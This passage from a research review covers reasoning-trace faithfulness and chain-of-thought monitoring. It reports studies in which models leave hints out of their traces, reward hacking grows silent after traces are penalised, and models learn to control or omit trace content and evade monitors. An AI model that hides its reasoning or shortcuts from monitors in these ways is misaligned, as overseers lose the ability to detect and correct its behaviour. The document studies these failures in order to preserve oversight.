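Yu and colleagues tried a cruder way to rely less on the scorer. They drew candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. On MATH problems of a difficulty that the scorer hadn't trained on, this raised the share of selections that kept at least one viable prefix by up to about 12 points. Even the most random setting raised it by 11 points. At that setting, a candidate that scores 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one that scores 0, so choosing candidates almost at random worked better than always keeping the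 highest-scoring ones. They measured this only at the selection stage, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

### Going back at random

Another remedy lets the program undo earlier choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) first shows how small errors build up when a program can only move forward. Suppose a model picks *a*, *b* or *c* at random at each position, and we want to sample strings without *c*. With a perfect scorer, the program would pick *a* and *b* equally often. If the scorer overrates every string ending in *a* by 10%, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time. The error is hard to notice in a short string, but a string of 1,000 letters will contain about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations.

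The VGB algorithm moves randomly up and down the tree of partial traces. Half the time it stays put, for technical reasons. Otherwise, it either removes the last step, with a weight equal to the current trace's score, or adds a step, with a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the new trace's score. If the scores are exact chances of success, moves forward and back are equally likely, because a trace's chance of success is the average over its possible next steps.

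An overestimated score upsets this balance in a useful way, because the lower scores one step later make the program likely to go back. Suppose the current trace scores 0.4 but all its possible next steps score 0.1. The weight for going back is 0.4 and the total weight for going forward is 0.1, so when the program moves, it goes back 80% of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error no longer grows with length if every partial score is within a constant factor of the truth and the program can check finished responses exactly. The finished responses then come as close as desired to the right distribution, but the number of moves needed to produce one grows roughly as the cube of its length. For scores that are accurate only on average, they prove a weaker result, that typical good responses don't become too rare.

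These guarantees are about sampling good responses in the right proportions rather than finding one correct answer, and the experiments reflect that aim. On bracket strings, VGB balanced accuracy and variety better than the simpler methods. When a small model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the target distribution of their lengths more closely than a forward-only method, but it did no better at matching the distribution of types. Rohatgi and colleagues didn't test VGB on mathematics problems.

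### Combining scores with votes

Fadeeva and colleagues combine step scores with majority voting. In their method, the model proposes one next step at a time, and the program accepts it with probability

(*V* · *Q*)^*α*,

where *V* is the estimated chance that the step is correct, *Q* is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from there, and *α* sets how much the program trusts them. With *α* = 10, a step whose product is twice as large is 1,024 times as likely to pass. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five at random, strongly favouring the higher scores. It builds five traces independently in this way and takes a majority vote on their answers.

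With *α* = 10, the method reached 81.1% on MATH, 70.3% on ScienceQA and 54.5% on CommonsenseQA. It averaged 63.1% over five benchmarks. A vote over 25 ordinary traces, weighted by the correctness scores, generated about as much text and averaged 59.4%.

Voting alone accounts for much of the recovery from the failure on science questions. When Fadeeva and colleagues still guided beam search by correctness but took a vote among the five finished traces, accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 44.8% to 62.1%. The search had evidently kept traces with right answers, and choosing the final one by score discarded them. Voting among traces guided by the chance of success brought the five-benchmark average to 60.7%, 2.4 points below the new method. But with *α* = 1, the new method averaged only 59.5%, so it needs a suitable value of *α*.

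Scoring the candidates also takes computation. By their estimate, the method with *α* = 10 used more than six times as much computation as a plain majority vote over 25 traces, which averaged 56.2%. They didn't report what a plain vote would achieve with the same total computation.

### Choosing among the model's own steps

Search can only choose among the steps the model proposes, however good the scorer is. If the model writes the key step 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that none of 16 candidates contains it, and a 53% chance that none of 64 does. Xiang and colleagues likewise note that, in theory, tree search can't find any solution that sampling complete attempts couldn't also find, though it can find solutions with less computation.

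The kind of control also depends on which score guides the search. A search guided by the chance of success could keep trace B, while one guided by correctness would rank trace A higher.

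## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Trace C reads exactly like trace A, but trace C's answer didn't depend on its steps. Checking the text alone can't reveal this difference, because both traces match the answer key, get the same step scores from a PRM, and contain the same two equations, which Lean proves. To find out whether the steps mattered, researchers have to rerun the model with either the trace or the question changed.

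### Changing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four changes on a 175-billion-parameter model:

- **Cutting the trace short.** They stopped it after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer already matches the one after the full trace, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
- **Inserting an error.** They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the model was probably not ignoring its trace.
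- **Rewording it.** A language model paraphrased the start of the trace without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.
- **Replacing it with filler.** They put rows of dots where the trace had been. If accuracy rises above that of an immediate answer, the model can do useful calculation without writing it down.

Rewording the steps left accuracy about the same on almost all of the eight multiple-choice tests, and filler didn't raise accuracy on any of them. This is evidence against hidden codes and hidden calculation in that model, but newer models may differ.

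Results for the other two changes varied widely from test to test. In the table, reliance is the area above a curve that plots how often the model keeps its original answer against how much of the trace comes before the cut or the error. A score of 0 means the change never affected the answer.

| Test | Reliance (cut short) | Reliance (error inserted) | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
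|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA, logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag, text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy, school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of those traces resemble trace C. A gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the model relies on the trace. On LogiQA, for example, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

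Editing a step gives better evidence when the answer changes than when it doesn't. If a researcher changes 12 to 13 in Ana's sum and the model still answers 8, the model may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as current reasoning models often do. Cutting the trace short has a similar weakness. If trace A stops after 4 × 3 = 12, most models can do the subtraction without writing it out and answer 8, but that doesn't show that the first line was useless.

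Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. The likely reason is that a model relies less on its written steps when it can answer without them.

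### Planting a hint

In another kind of test, researchers change the question by adding a hint that points to one option, then see whether the model switches to that option and whether its trace mentions the hint. For example, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models solved examples with a misleading pattern in the position of the right answers. The models' answers followed the pattern, but their traces gave other reasons.

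Suppose Ana's sum is a multiple-choice question, and the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is 9. If the model switches from 8 to 9 and writes 20 − 12 = 9 without mentioning the professor, the trace omits the reason for the switch. The written steps may still have affected the answer, because the hint may have worked by changing them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, April 2025) tested two reasoning models on MMLU and GPQA questions with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer. Anthropic also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

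A model may also reach the hinted answer without using the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem with an earlier version of Anthropic's test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). That version counted a right answer after a wrong first attempt as a sign that the model had used the hint. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 GPQA questions twice, with no hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time but got 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's later work corrected for guesses spread evenly over the options, but a model that has already ruled out two options will guess right more often than this correction assumes.

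Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA without a hint and then with each of six hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so a model was unlikely to reach that option by solving the question. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times.

Young classified these cases in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint, not just whether it mentioned the hint. The second method was a keyword search, with three other language models judging the unclear cases. The table gives the share of traces that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

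| Hint | What the prompt contained | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag containing an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

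The sixth hint moved the target to the first position in the list and changed only 186 answers.

The overall rate was 69.7% by Sonnet's verdicts, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. That fits Sonnet's verdicts, but under the second method, models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. They apparently mentioned the professor and then gave other reasons for their answer. Young also writes that the models' ranking is stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under one and first under the other.

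DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judges used different criteria. These rates therefore depend heavily on the design of the test.

The final response is less informative than the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words connected with the hint, using almost the same cases. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the response in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. These figures are rough because responses are usually much shorter than traces, and some keywords, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", can appear for other reasons.

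### Deleting one step at a time

The tests so far mostly judge a trace as a whole. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, test its individual sentences. A sentence is *necessary* if the answer changes when they delete it, and *sufficient* if the model gives the same answer when it sees only that sentence. If *N* and *S* are the shares of necessary and sufficient sentences, the trace's score is

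*N*(1 − *S*).

A score near 1 means that nearly every sentence matters and almost none is enough alone. On GSM8K, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.913 × (1 − 0.057) = 0.86. The table shows *N* and *S* for seven of the 16 main models, on GSM8K and on a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | GSM8K: necessary | GSM8K: sufficient |
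|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% | 11.1% |
| Grok-4, reasoning on | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, use their written steps to reach their answers, while most general-purpose models write steps that their answers don't depend on. They also found that prompting a model to rely on its steps is hard. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the share of necessary steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

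The difference in the numbers is large, but it is doubtful that reinforcement learning explains it. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 learned by imitating the full model's traces and had no reinforcement learning of its own. Grok-4's developer has not disclosed how it was trained, so Basu and Chakraborty classify it as lacking such training based on how it behaved in their tests. They also count GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, while Young lists it as trained by reinforcement learning. They cite work in which rewarding right answers made traces less faithful. Similarly, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that outcome training can produce a model that doesn't need its trace.

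Some of the figures are also hard to believe. A review is either positive or negative, so random guessing would match o4-mini's original answer about half the time. When o4-mini saw a single sentence, its answer matched only 1.6% of the time. It probably often gave no usable answer, which the formula would count as a different one. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on the same task when asked to answer without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried other prompts, got 0%, and concluded that the model can't answer without working through steps, but guessing would score far higher than that.

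Deletion can also make useful steps look useless. If someone deletes the first line of trace A, the second line still contains 20 − 12 = 8. If they delete the second line, the model can do the subtraction itself. The model can reach the answer with either line alone, so the trace scores 0 even if the model needed both lines when it wrote them. A stronger model is better at filling in missing steps, so low scores may partly reflect the model's ability.

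Redundancy could explain even the lowest scores. If a trace contains two complete routes to the answer, each step is individually unnecessary, because deleting a step from one route leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain these scores. They argue that if a trace contains *k* independent routes, at most 1/*k* of its steps can be necessary, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes. But their premise makes 1,000 the maximum number of routes, not the minimum.

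### Steps that look important and steps that are

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance without editing the trace. They stop the trace just before the step and sample 50 continuations, then do the same just after the step. They measure importance by the step's advantage, which here means how much the step raises the share of continuations that end in the original trace's answer. Because this version counts matches with the model's own answer instead of correct answers, it can also find the step that led to a wrong answer.

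One trace on a geometry problem contains two similar passages that raise a possible error, the first in the problem setup and the second in the coordinates of point A. The first passage had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94% (roughly 26 to 47 of the 50 continuations), an advantage of 0.42.

Du and colleagues call a step *consequential* if they are at least 95% sure that it raises or lowers the chance by more than 0.1. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, about 2% of all steps were consequential.

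The researchers then tested whether another model could find these steps by reading the text. Language models with up to 32 billion parameters did better than chance, but the best of them scored only about a ninth of what was possible given the sampling noise. Training models specifically for the task helped, mainly with wrong solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions. In right solutions, only 8% to 16% were, although about 72% was possible given the sampling noise.

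This is a problem for anyone who reads a correct solution to learn how the model found it, because the sentence that looks like the breakthrough often isn't the real one. But the study used small solvers, and a stronger judge might find more of the important steps.

Du and colleagues also applied the measure to a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time with reasoning on, 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and added a hint that the author was not in the wrong. With the hint, the model's agreement with that verdict rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most hinted traces, the answer was nearly settled before the first step, and even a step that mentioned the hint did not change it. A trace can therefore accurately mention an influence on the answer without itself affecting the answer.

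An advantage of 0 doesn't prove that a step was useless. A model that always calculates 4 × 3 = 12 correctly will reach 8 from any point in trace A, so both steps have an advantage of 0 even if the model needs them. Trace C gives the same result, so telling the two traces apart still requires changing the 12.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean for people who rely on traces. Sceptics argue that a trace shouldn't count as an explanation when models often leave out what influenced them. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. A doctor who trusts an incomplete trace might never learn what the diagnosis depended on.

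METR argues that this sets the wrong standard. It compares a trace to a scratchpad, which should contain the work that a model can't do without writing it down but need not record every influence. METR copied three of Anthropic's hints and found that every model it tested could read the answer from them immediately, with at least 99% confidence, so a model doesn't need to write anything about hints like these.

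METR therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One of the harder hints gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B on mathematics problems that the model being tested had failed in all ten earlier attempts. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so a right answer almost certainly came from the hint.

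METR examined 21,272 traces where the model needed to work out the hint in writing. A trace passed if it showed the main steps of that work or mentioned the hint, which is a looser standard than Anthropic's, and only three plausibly failed. For example, if the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a trace passes if the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and later adds 7 to get 23, because the calculation is there even though the stated source is false. When METR passed only traces that mentioned the hint, traces often failed, even on hard hints.

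A second model, OpenAI's o3, read the traces without seeing the hints. It detected 99.3% of the traces in which a model had used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It detected about 99% even for the easiest hints, so a trace can contain evidence that something is wrong without identifying the problem. But the comparison traces came from problems that the models could sometimes solve, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the hints, which may have led them to mention the hints more often.

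Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They attribute the earlier failures to rationalisation, in which the model has already settled on an answer and the trace only justifies it. They argue that the trace can be monitored when the model needs it to reach the answer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's details and laboratory results. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so it couldn't have settled on that diagnosis beforehand. They then removed one detail at a time from the question and sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of the question.

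Let *p*₁ be the chance of a right diagnosis with the detail and *p*₀ the chance without it. The detail must have influenced at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

of the right diagnoses. If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, *R* is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. On average, *R* was at least 19% for one of two details, the patient's sex and a field labelled "query on thyroxine", and at least 24% for the other. The traces almost never used either detail in their reasoning.

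Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model used the trace for the laboratory results and took the patient's sex into account only at the end, without writing about it. They took traces written without that detail and added it to the question once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the detail's full effect, or 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore come through changes in the trace, although the model didn't name the patient's sex as a reason.

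This shows that a necessary trace can still leave out an important influence, at least in models of up to 31 billion parameters. The finding is compatible with METR's main result because the two studies looked for different things. METR's hard hints took several steps to work out, and those steps appeared in the trace, whereas a patient's sex takes no working out and can slightly bias many steps. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will become visible if the model has to spend enough consecutive tokens on it, but they haven't tested this.

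Results on an easy task therefore tell us little about a hard one. A model that can use a professor's opinion without mentioning it in the trace may still have to write out a long calculation or plan. A trace that shows the whole calculation may also omit a simple bias that affected it. Difficulty also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues' larger models relied less on their traces for the same sums, so a calculation that one model has to write down may not appear in the trace of a larger successor.

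## Grading reasoning and reading it for warning signs

Process rewards change what a model writes in its trace. Developers also read traces for signs that a model is cheating or planning something it shouldn't, and process rewards can interfere with this. If a model was trained against a grader, a trace with no warning signs may mean that the model behaved well, or only that it learned not to write what the grader penalizes.

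In 2023, OpenAI argued that rewarding reasoning steps would make models safer. That position is in tension with its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), which describes the reasoning trace as a private space where training doesn't penalize the content of the reasoning.

### A penalty applied by accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

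*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a more detailed passage from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to reward hacking appeared. Over the same period, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

These figures suggest that open hacking fell much less than the vocabulary did. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, 89 times openly and 11 silently. If hacking rose by 26%, the model would hack 126 times at the end, about 80 times openly and 46 silently. Open hacking would then have fallen by about a tenth, while silent hacking roughly quadrupled.

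In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the traces, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though two small runs are too few to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### The argument against grading traces

The case for leaving traces alone has five premises:

1. Traces reveal some misbehaviour that actions and answers don't.
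2. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the model did to produce it.
3. A model can often misbehave in the same way without writing about it.
4. Dropping the words can raise the reward more than changing the behaviour does.
5. Once the words have gone, a developer can't tell from the trace whether the behaviour has gone too.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the opportunity to read traces fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. It doesn't go as far as saying that developers shouldn't grade traces at all, though that would follow.

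Research at OpenAI in 2025 supports the first premise. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating on coding tests, while one that also read the trace caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model's reasoning, it cheated less but didn't stop, and its traces no longer mentioned cheating. Google also found a loss of open discussion, but its result for the amount of cheating was different.

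The second premise describes how reinforcement learning works. Whether the third holds depends on the task, because METR's hint tests suggest that a model can't easily leave out a long calculation that it needs to write down.

A small calculation shows when the fourth premise holds. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. Passing earns a reward of 1, with 0.8 subtracted if the trace mentions a shortcut. The average reward is then 0.4 for honest work, 0.2 for a shortcut mentioned in the trace and 1 for a shortcut left unmentioned. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it wouldn't reduce the reward for the unmentioned shortcut.

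Now suppose the penalty depends on a check of the code itself, which catches a shortcut with probability *q*. Any shortcut then earns an average reward of 1 − 0.8*q*, whether or not the trace mentions it, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. Honest work earns a higher average reward once *q* is above 0.75. The first version gives the model a reason to hide shortcuts because the penalty depends on whether the trace mentions them.

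### Three kinds of grade

The five premises don't apply equally to every grade. For example, a reward for correct arithmetic could use a calculator to check each equation, so that 4 × 3 = 12 earns credit and 4 × 3 = 14 earns none. If missing equations also earn nothing, the model can't gain credit by leaving them out. It might still write true equations beside an answer that it got some other way, as in trace C. A reader would then lose a sign that the model had miscalculated, but a false product reveals little about the model's intentions anyway, so the argument gives little reason to avoid this reward.

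Rewarding proofs that pass a check is riskier. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier is a trained model, so the model writing the proofs can learn to produce errors the verifier misses. The reward can also train the writer to leave out its doubts about a lemma, unless admitting flaws earns some credit, as it does in DeepSeek's system. But someone can check a finished proof without knowing how the model found it, and grading the proof does little harm to oversight if the developer looks for warning signs in a different text.

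The argument succeeds when training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut, because all five premises hold. The mention is the warning sign, and the model can stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it. Google's run is a direct example.

So the argument supports only a partial ban on grading. A developer can reward claims that a checker can test against the problem, but shouldn't penalise a model for disclosing what it is doing. This rule is harder to apply when the grader is a language model asked to score "good reasoning", because it may mark down an admission of cheating even if nobody told it to.

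### Leaving the trace ungraded

One apparent fix is to have the model write a trace and then a separate solution, and to grade only the solution. Google's comparison run suggests that hiding the trace from the grader helps a good deal, but it doesn't remove the pressure entirely.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which grading only the output can still change the trace. First, a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs generalises and starts writing safe-looking traces as well. Second, the model computes its output from the trace that comes before it, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, training reinforces the trace too.

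The second mechanism is easy to see in GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Even if the grader never reads the trace, the update changes how likely the model is to write it again. The paper's two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

Other parts of training can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, models learned to hack while their traces described solving the problem honestly. If the reference copy's traces describe honest work, such a penalty would favour keeping that wording even after the behaviour had changed.

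A separate trace removes the most direct conflict but still needs testing, like any other trace. It also has a drawback for anyone who wants sound reasoning, because the graded solution may be correct without showing how the model reached its answer.

### Measuring monitorability

To find out whether training has damaged traces, developers need a measure. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Its December 2025 evaluations cover 24 environments and fall into three groups:

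- **Intervention** tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- **Process** tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to tell which one the model took.
- **Outcome-property** tests use a property that researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

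The score, called G-mean², is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and clears 90% of the cases without it scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. G-mean² tests a monitor's predictions, whereas Emmons and colleagues rate the legibility and coverage of the trace itself.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models of the time could be monitored fairly well. In almost every setting, reading the trace worked much better than reading only actions and outputs, and longer traces were easier to monitor. Scores were very low, however, on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

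OpenAI also compared models trained with different amounts of computation. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a *monitorability tax*. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the general pattern.

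Asking the models a follow-up question, such as whether they had used a hint, also helped the monitor. The new reasoning trace helped more than the new answer, which suggests that the models' answers to users revealed less than their reasoning did.

### A downward trend

The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control over traces as a safety advantage, because a model that can't follow instructions about its trace probably can't shape the trace for a monitor either. But models need the same skill to produce traces in JSON or under 200 words, so users who want such traces are at odds with overseers who would prefer models to lack it.

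OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document for a model it released in September, reports a sharp rise in this skill. Astra followed the instructions in about 61% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. It evaded monitors in some tests, but the system card reports no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write out.

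The trend isn't the same at every company. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had even more control over its reasoning trace than the models current in October 2026. Nobody noticed this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

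One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports AISI figures showing that Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. According to Astra's system card, an earlier AISI estimate may have been too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

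AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do under explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. Likewise, a model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two stand-ins for monitorability, how well a model can work without a reasoning trace and how well it can control one. Models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) could do more without a trace, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls these measures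 imperfect but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

This seems to conflict with its 2025 finding that two large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably damaged monitorability, but the two studies measured different things. A model can gain control over its trace before it starts using that control. The earlier study also included a caveat that larger runs might have a different effect.

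If better text prediction is a cause, the problem will be hard to avoid, because the first stage of training aims to improve text prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) therefore asks all leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without writing out their reasoning.

### Training for monitorability

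Some training makes reasoning traces more monitorable even when that isn't the goal. OpenAI saw monitorability rise in the early steps of its reinforcement learning runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) also found that training on final answers can raise it. Problems of medium difficulty helped more than very hard ones, and allowing longer traces could reduce the gain even when the extra length improved performance.

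The paper suggests that the gain comes largely from models settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. Greater monitorability also often coincided with less attention from the answer to the trace (attention measures how strongly the model draws on earlier text). This is some reason to doubt that the answers had come to depend more on the written steps. Experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues give another reason, since some of their models did not need their traces after outcome training.

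A more deliberate approach rewards traces for being informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the trace, *O* the output and *Y* the property that a monitor looks for, such as cheating. If *δ* is the most accuracy that an ideal monitor can gain by reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

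*δ* ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)),

where *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the information that the trace adds about the property. Developers often don't know in advance which property will matter, so the researchers maximise the information about the whole output instead. The two are related by

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

The last term is information about the output that is unrelated to the property. For example, a trace might show which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats. An informative trace is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

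For training, the model samples *n* rollouts of the same prompt. Rollout *i*, with trace *z*ᵢ and output *o*ᵢ, earns

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) [log *π*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ *π*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length and *π* the model's probability. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer to Ana's sum is always 8 whatever the trace contains, the reward is 0. It would also be 0 if four different traces all worked the sum out properly, so the method has most to work with when outputs vary.

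*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a second paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), adds two refinements. The first caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the others. The second limits how far the output that follows a given trace may change, which makes it harder for the model to give its words a private meaning.

They tested the method on three models that earlier training had left with less informative reasoning traces. The first was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to shorten its reasoning. Another language model gave its traces a score from 0 to 4 that combined Emmons and colleagues' measures of coverage and legibility.

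| Test | Before shortening | After shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The second was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while being monitored. Before the new training, a monitor reading its traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward, the monitor caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changes to the output, it caught 54.5%, but false alarms reached 20.1%. When the training rewarded longer traces instead, detection rose only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain.

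Training on artificial documents had made the third model less monitorable. The method recovered less than half of the first model's lost monitorability on two of the three tests, so the paper's summary overstates that model's result by claiming that most or all of the loss was recovered across the three models. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the second model's cheating.

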